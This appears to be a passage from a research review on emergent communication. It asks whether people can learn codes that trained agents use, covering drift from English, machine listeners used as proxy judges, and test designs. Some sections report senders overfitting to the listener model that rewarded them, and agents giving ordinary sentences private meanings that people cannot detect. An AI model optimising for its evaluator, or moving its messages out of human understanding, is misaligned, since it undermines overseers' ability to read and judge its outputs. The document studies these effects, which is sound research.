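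| Training of the sketching agents | Lines | Classes of the ten photographs | Accuracy with feedback | Difference from the group without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game only | 20 | Can repeat | 13.9% | +5.6 points |
| Game and perceptual loss | 20 | Can repeat | 37.8% | −0.5 points |
| Game and perceptual loss | 50 | Can repeat | 42.8% | +5.6 points |
| Game and perceptual loss | 20 | All different | 32.2% | +8.3 points |
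| Game and perceptual loss | 50 | All different | 41.7% | +2.8 points |

Mihai and Hare report a significant improvement only in the first row, with p < 0.0001, but their printed averages and spreads do not support such a small value. If the spreads are standard deviations across six people, a t-test gives p of about 0.05, and if they are standard errors, p is about 0.4. The results are at most a hint of learning, since people with feedback found the target in about 25 of 180 games and people without it in about 15, while guessing would give 18.

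People also had very little practice. Each person saw 30 sketches per setting, or about three for each of the ten classes, while the trained receiver had played about 1.2 million games, judging by the training times in the paper. Mihai and Hare themselves suggest that 30 games may be too few.

An average over all 30 games can also hide progress. Someone who improved steadily from 10% to 18% would average 14%, about the score in the first row. Comparing the first ten games with the last ten would have been more informative.

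Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave people more practice in their experiment with made-up words, which had 45 participants and sessions of about 70 minutes. After two rounds of study, the 30 people who would later play in pairs were right in 47.0% of guessing trials. When they had to write the word for a picture, they were right only 10.4% of the time.

Some of this gap comes from luck, because guessing correctly among a few options is much easier than writing the right word by chance. If the guessing trials had four options, as the later game did, correcting for lucky guesses would reduce the 47% to 29%, which is still almost three times the writing score.

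The 15 human pairs then used the words in a game with four pictures, where random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Their success rate rose from 52% in the first round to 80% in the fourth. But the pairs quickly replaced most of the words they had studied, keeping only parts of them. Their progress therefore shows how well two people can build a code together.

The other 15 people played with the language model Llama 3 70B but were told that their partner was human. These pairs reached 66%. The model also changed its words during the game, so the result is encouraging for codes that people and machines shape together. It doesn't show that people could learn a code that agents have already settled on.

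Testing whether people can learn the code would require a trained sender that no longer changes. Participants would play a few hundred rounds with feedback, then take a test on new images without feedback. A control group would practise with the same signals shuffled among the images. Both groups could memorise which signals went with the practice images, but only the group with the real code could do better than guessing on new ones.

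### Messages that drift from human usage

Agents that start with English pose a different problem, because training can move their messages away from what people understand. In their 2020 study, Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift:

- In structural drift, the grammar breaks down. One sender produced *it is camping camping*, with the last word repeated many times. The receiver trained with this sender found the target in 82% of difficult pairs, and people found it in 62%.
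- In semantic drift, a word changes its meaning. Another sender wrote *the tent is in the tree*, apparently using *tree* for the ground.
- In pragmatic drift, the message is good English and true of the target, but the agents have given it an extra private meaning, as with *Mike has a hat*.

Pragmatic drift is the hardest to detect, since nothing is wrong with the sentence. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues built a sender that could only choose among captions people had written for the target. They then let training change more and more of the two agents:

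| What training could change | Accuracy of the trained receiver | Human accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sender's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| The choice of caption and the sender's image network | 92% | 90% |
| The choice of caption and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% |

The trained receiver gained eight points, but people did not improve. Their score fell from 92% to 88%, though it is less certain that they did worse. If each percentage is based on 400 human answers, as in the main experiment, the drop is just under two standard errors.

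### Machine listeners as stand-ins

If a program could predict which messages people understand, researchers could test thousands of senders at little cost. The receiver trained with the sender is a poor choice for this because it shares the sender's private conventions. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore trained a separate listener on human captions and left it unchanged.

This fixed listener predicted people's accuracy well for nine senders that produced their own English sentences. Its accuracy differed from people's by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 11.4 points for the receivers trained with those senders. Its predictions were worse for captions written by people, where it scored five to nine points below human listeners.

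The predictions became worse when the fixed listener also supplied the rewards. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of the senders this way:

| Sender | Fixed listener, before | People, before | Fixed listener, after | People, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caption writer, later trained on the game | 77% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Captions and game learned at once | 71% | 71% | 80% | 68% |
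| Selector among 20 captions, first design | 81% | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Selector among 20 captions, second design | 84% | 86% | 88% | 87% |

On average, the listener's accuracy rose by about seven points and people's by about two. The senders had evidently adapted to this particular listener, and only part of what they learned helped people. A machine listener that has helped to train a sender should therefore not also be used to evaluate it.

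Other studies disagree about how much the gains measured between programs carry over to people. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), people questioned a program about a secret image and then clicked on images until they found it. One version of the program imitated human answers. Another had also practised with a questioning program, which earlier research had found made the two programs better at the game.

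Across 560 games, people needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the first version and 7.19 with the practised one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.44), and Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that better performance between machines does not seem to predict better performance with people.

The study's own data suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people took the place of the questioner, the program that had improved most with practice. When programs played both roles, replacing the basic questioner with the practised one reduced the number of guesses by 0.6 to 0.9, while replacing the basic answerer with the practised one reduced it by at most 0.3. The experiment with people was also too small to rule out a reduction of 0.3 guesses, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 guesses fewer to 1.1 more.

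*Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger mismatch. A program captioned one of ten nearly identical video frames, and another program or a person had to find the frame. The researchers chose 1,044 cases so that the program would succeed in exactly half. People given the same captions succeeded in 12.8%, slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. When people wrote the captions, human accuracy was 54.3% and the program's was 16.3%.

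The program normally scored below 50%. On the full set, it scored 27.9% with machine captions and 17.4% with human captions, so a researcher who relied on it would have ranked the two sources in the wrong order. The captioner and the listener used the same kind of image network, CLIP, which may have helped them respond to details that people ignored.

In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, tuning captions for a machine listener helped people too. The captioner earned rewards when CLIP could pick its target from 100 images. Afterwards, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used the captions to choose among ten similar photographs:

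| Captions | CLIP, 100 images | People, ten similar images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captioner before tuning | 82.5% | 36.2% |
| Captioner after tuning | 94.4% | 47.6% |
| Text written by people for web pages | 81.6% | 42.8% |

If each of the 500 sets of images received one answer per caption type, the improvement from tuning is nearly four standard errors. The lead over human text is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. That text is also a poor standard for human captions, because people wrote it to accompany web pages, not to help anyone find an image. CLIP correctly predicted the benefit of tuning, but it scored the untuned captions about as highly as the human ones, although people did better with the human ones.

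The two experiments probably differ because their captions contained different kinds of information. Tuning led the captioner to use more words such as *red*, *blue* and *denim*, which people can check against a photograph. Captions of video frames often contained nothing a person could use to tell one frame from the next.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained vision-language models, which process images and text, to describe an object in a photograph. Other models acted as listeners during training. People then heard the descriptions and tried to click on the object. A description counted as correct if at least two of three people found the object. Accuracy was 75.2% before training and 86.0% for the best trained model.

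Another speaker earned rewards only for the words that a listener model needed before it first pointed to the object. It learned to use two words on average, and human accuracy fell to 66.8%. On a measure combining accuracy with brevity, this speaker scored higher than the untrained one when the answers came from a separate judge model, Qwen2.5-VL, but lower when they came from people.

A judge that works for one kind of image may fail for another. The best openly available model that Junker and colleagues tested in 2025 scored 87.5% on single colour patches, close to the 90.0% that people scored. On grids of nine patches, the model scored 66.5% and people scored 92.7%. The comparison slightly favours people, who could ask the speaker questions during the game, while the models only read the finished conversation. Current models may do better, but researchers would still have to check them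 on the images used in their own studies.

Results also depend on which model acts as the listener. In the flag experiment by Carmeli and colleagues, GPT-4o beat the human participants, but the average score of four model listeners was within five points of the human score in every condition. A model may also guess without indicating that it is guessing. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, 2026) instructed three vision-language models to request clarification when they were unsure, but the models often failed to detect their uncertainty.

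Models are also a poor guide to how easily people would learn a code. Llama 3 70B was right in 97.3% of the guessing trials, compared with 47.0% for people, because its prompt contained the full list of words and meanings.

Machine listeners are still useful for discarding senders that nobody is likely to understand. Researchers should choose the listener before seeing any results, keep it out of training, and compare its choices with people's on a random sample of the same signals. They should base reported human accuracy only on people's choices.

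### Predicting the signal for a new image

A more demanding test reverses the task. After studying examples, the participant sees a new image and predicts which token the sender would use for it. With ten tokens, guessing is right 10% of the time, and about 24 independent answers are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 30% from chance.

Asking people to choose the token for an image shows whether they know where one token's meaning ends and another's begins. Someone who thinks the token for animals means "dog" will choose the dog over a truck in a two-image test, but will probably pick the wrong token for a horse. The result also doesn't depend on which distractor image the researchers chose, because the wrong options are the sender's other tokens.

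The final labelling test in *Shaping Shared Languages* was similar. Pairs whose words had a more regular structure labelled the new pictures more consistently (a correlation of 0.83). With a fixed emergent code, researchers could also compare each prediction with the signal the sender sends.

The main expense is paying people for the time it takes to teach them the code. At $12 an hour, 45 people for 70 minutes each would cost $630, while 1,500 quick choices cost $45 at the rates paid in 2021. If the sender uses two tokens interchangeably, scoring should accept either one, because a person who understands both will match the sender's choice only half the time. The test also needs equal numbers of images for each token, because if one token covered 60% of the images, a person could score 60% by always naming it. If the sender saw both images in training, participants have to see both too,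 because the sender may have no fixed token for a single image.

### Explaining the signal in words

Researchers can also ask people to write down what a signal means. Two participants with the same accuracy might write "animals" and "brown things", a difference their choices did not show. Researchers can then use these explanations to choose new test images, such as a white horse beside a brown chair.

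Judging explanations is subjective, but researchers can test them on a second group of people who have not seen the signal in use. These people would read an explanation, then predict which new images the sender uses the signal for. Their accuracy measures how much of the rule the explanation contains.

This requires twice as many people, and participants can easily have a language model write their answers. A poor explanation is also weak evidence of poor understanding, since most English speakers use *a* and *the* correctly but would struggle to state the rules. Participants may also think of a good explanation only when asked, so researchers should compare it with their earlier choices.

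### Using the signal as a sender

In the third test, the participant sees a target image and chooses a signal, which the trained receiver uses to try to find the target. This tests whether someone can use the code, not only recognise it. The drop from 47.0% to 10.4% in the study with made-up words suggests that the difference between these abilities can be large. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found a similar gap in language models, many of which are much better at judging whether wording suits a situation than at producing suitable wording.

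When people send signals, researchers can also look for the kind of misunderstanding that Kondylidis and colleagues found. They can save the signals a participant sends and later show them to the same person as a receiver. In the simulations, the agents would have failed this check in about half of the rounds, although they were winning nearly all of them.

When a message fails, the fault may lie with the trained receiver rather than the sender. In the 2022 caption experiment, the program found only 16.3% of the targets from human captions, while people found 54.3% from the same captions. Researchers can separate the two causes by also giving each message to a second person who has learned the code. If that person finds the target and the trained receiver doesn't, the sender probably used the signal sensibly, and the receiver has learned something narrower than the code people were taught.
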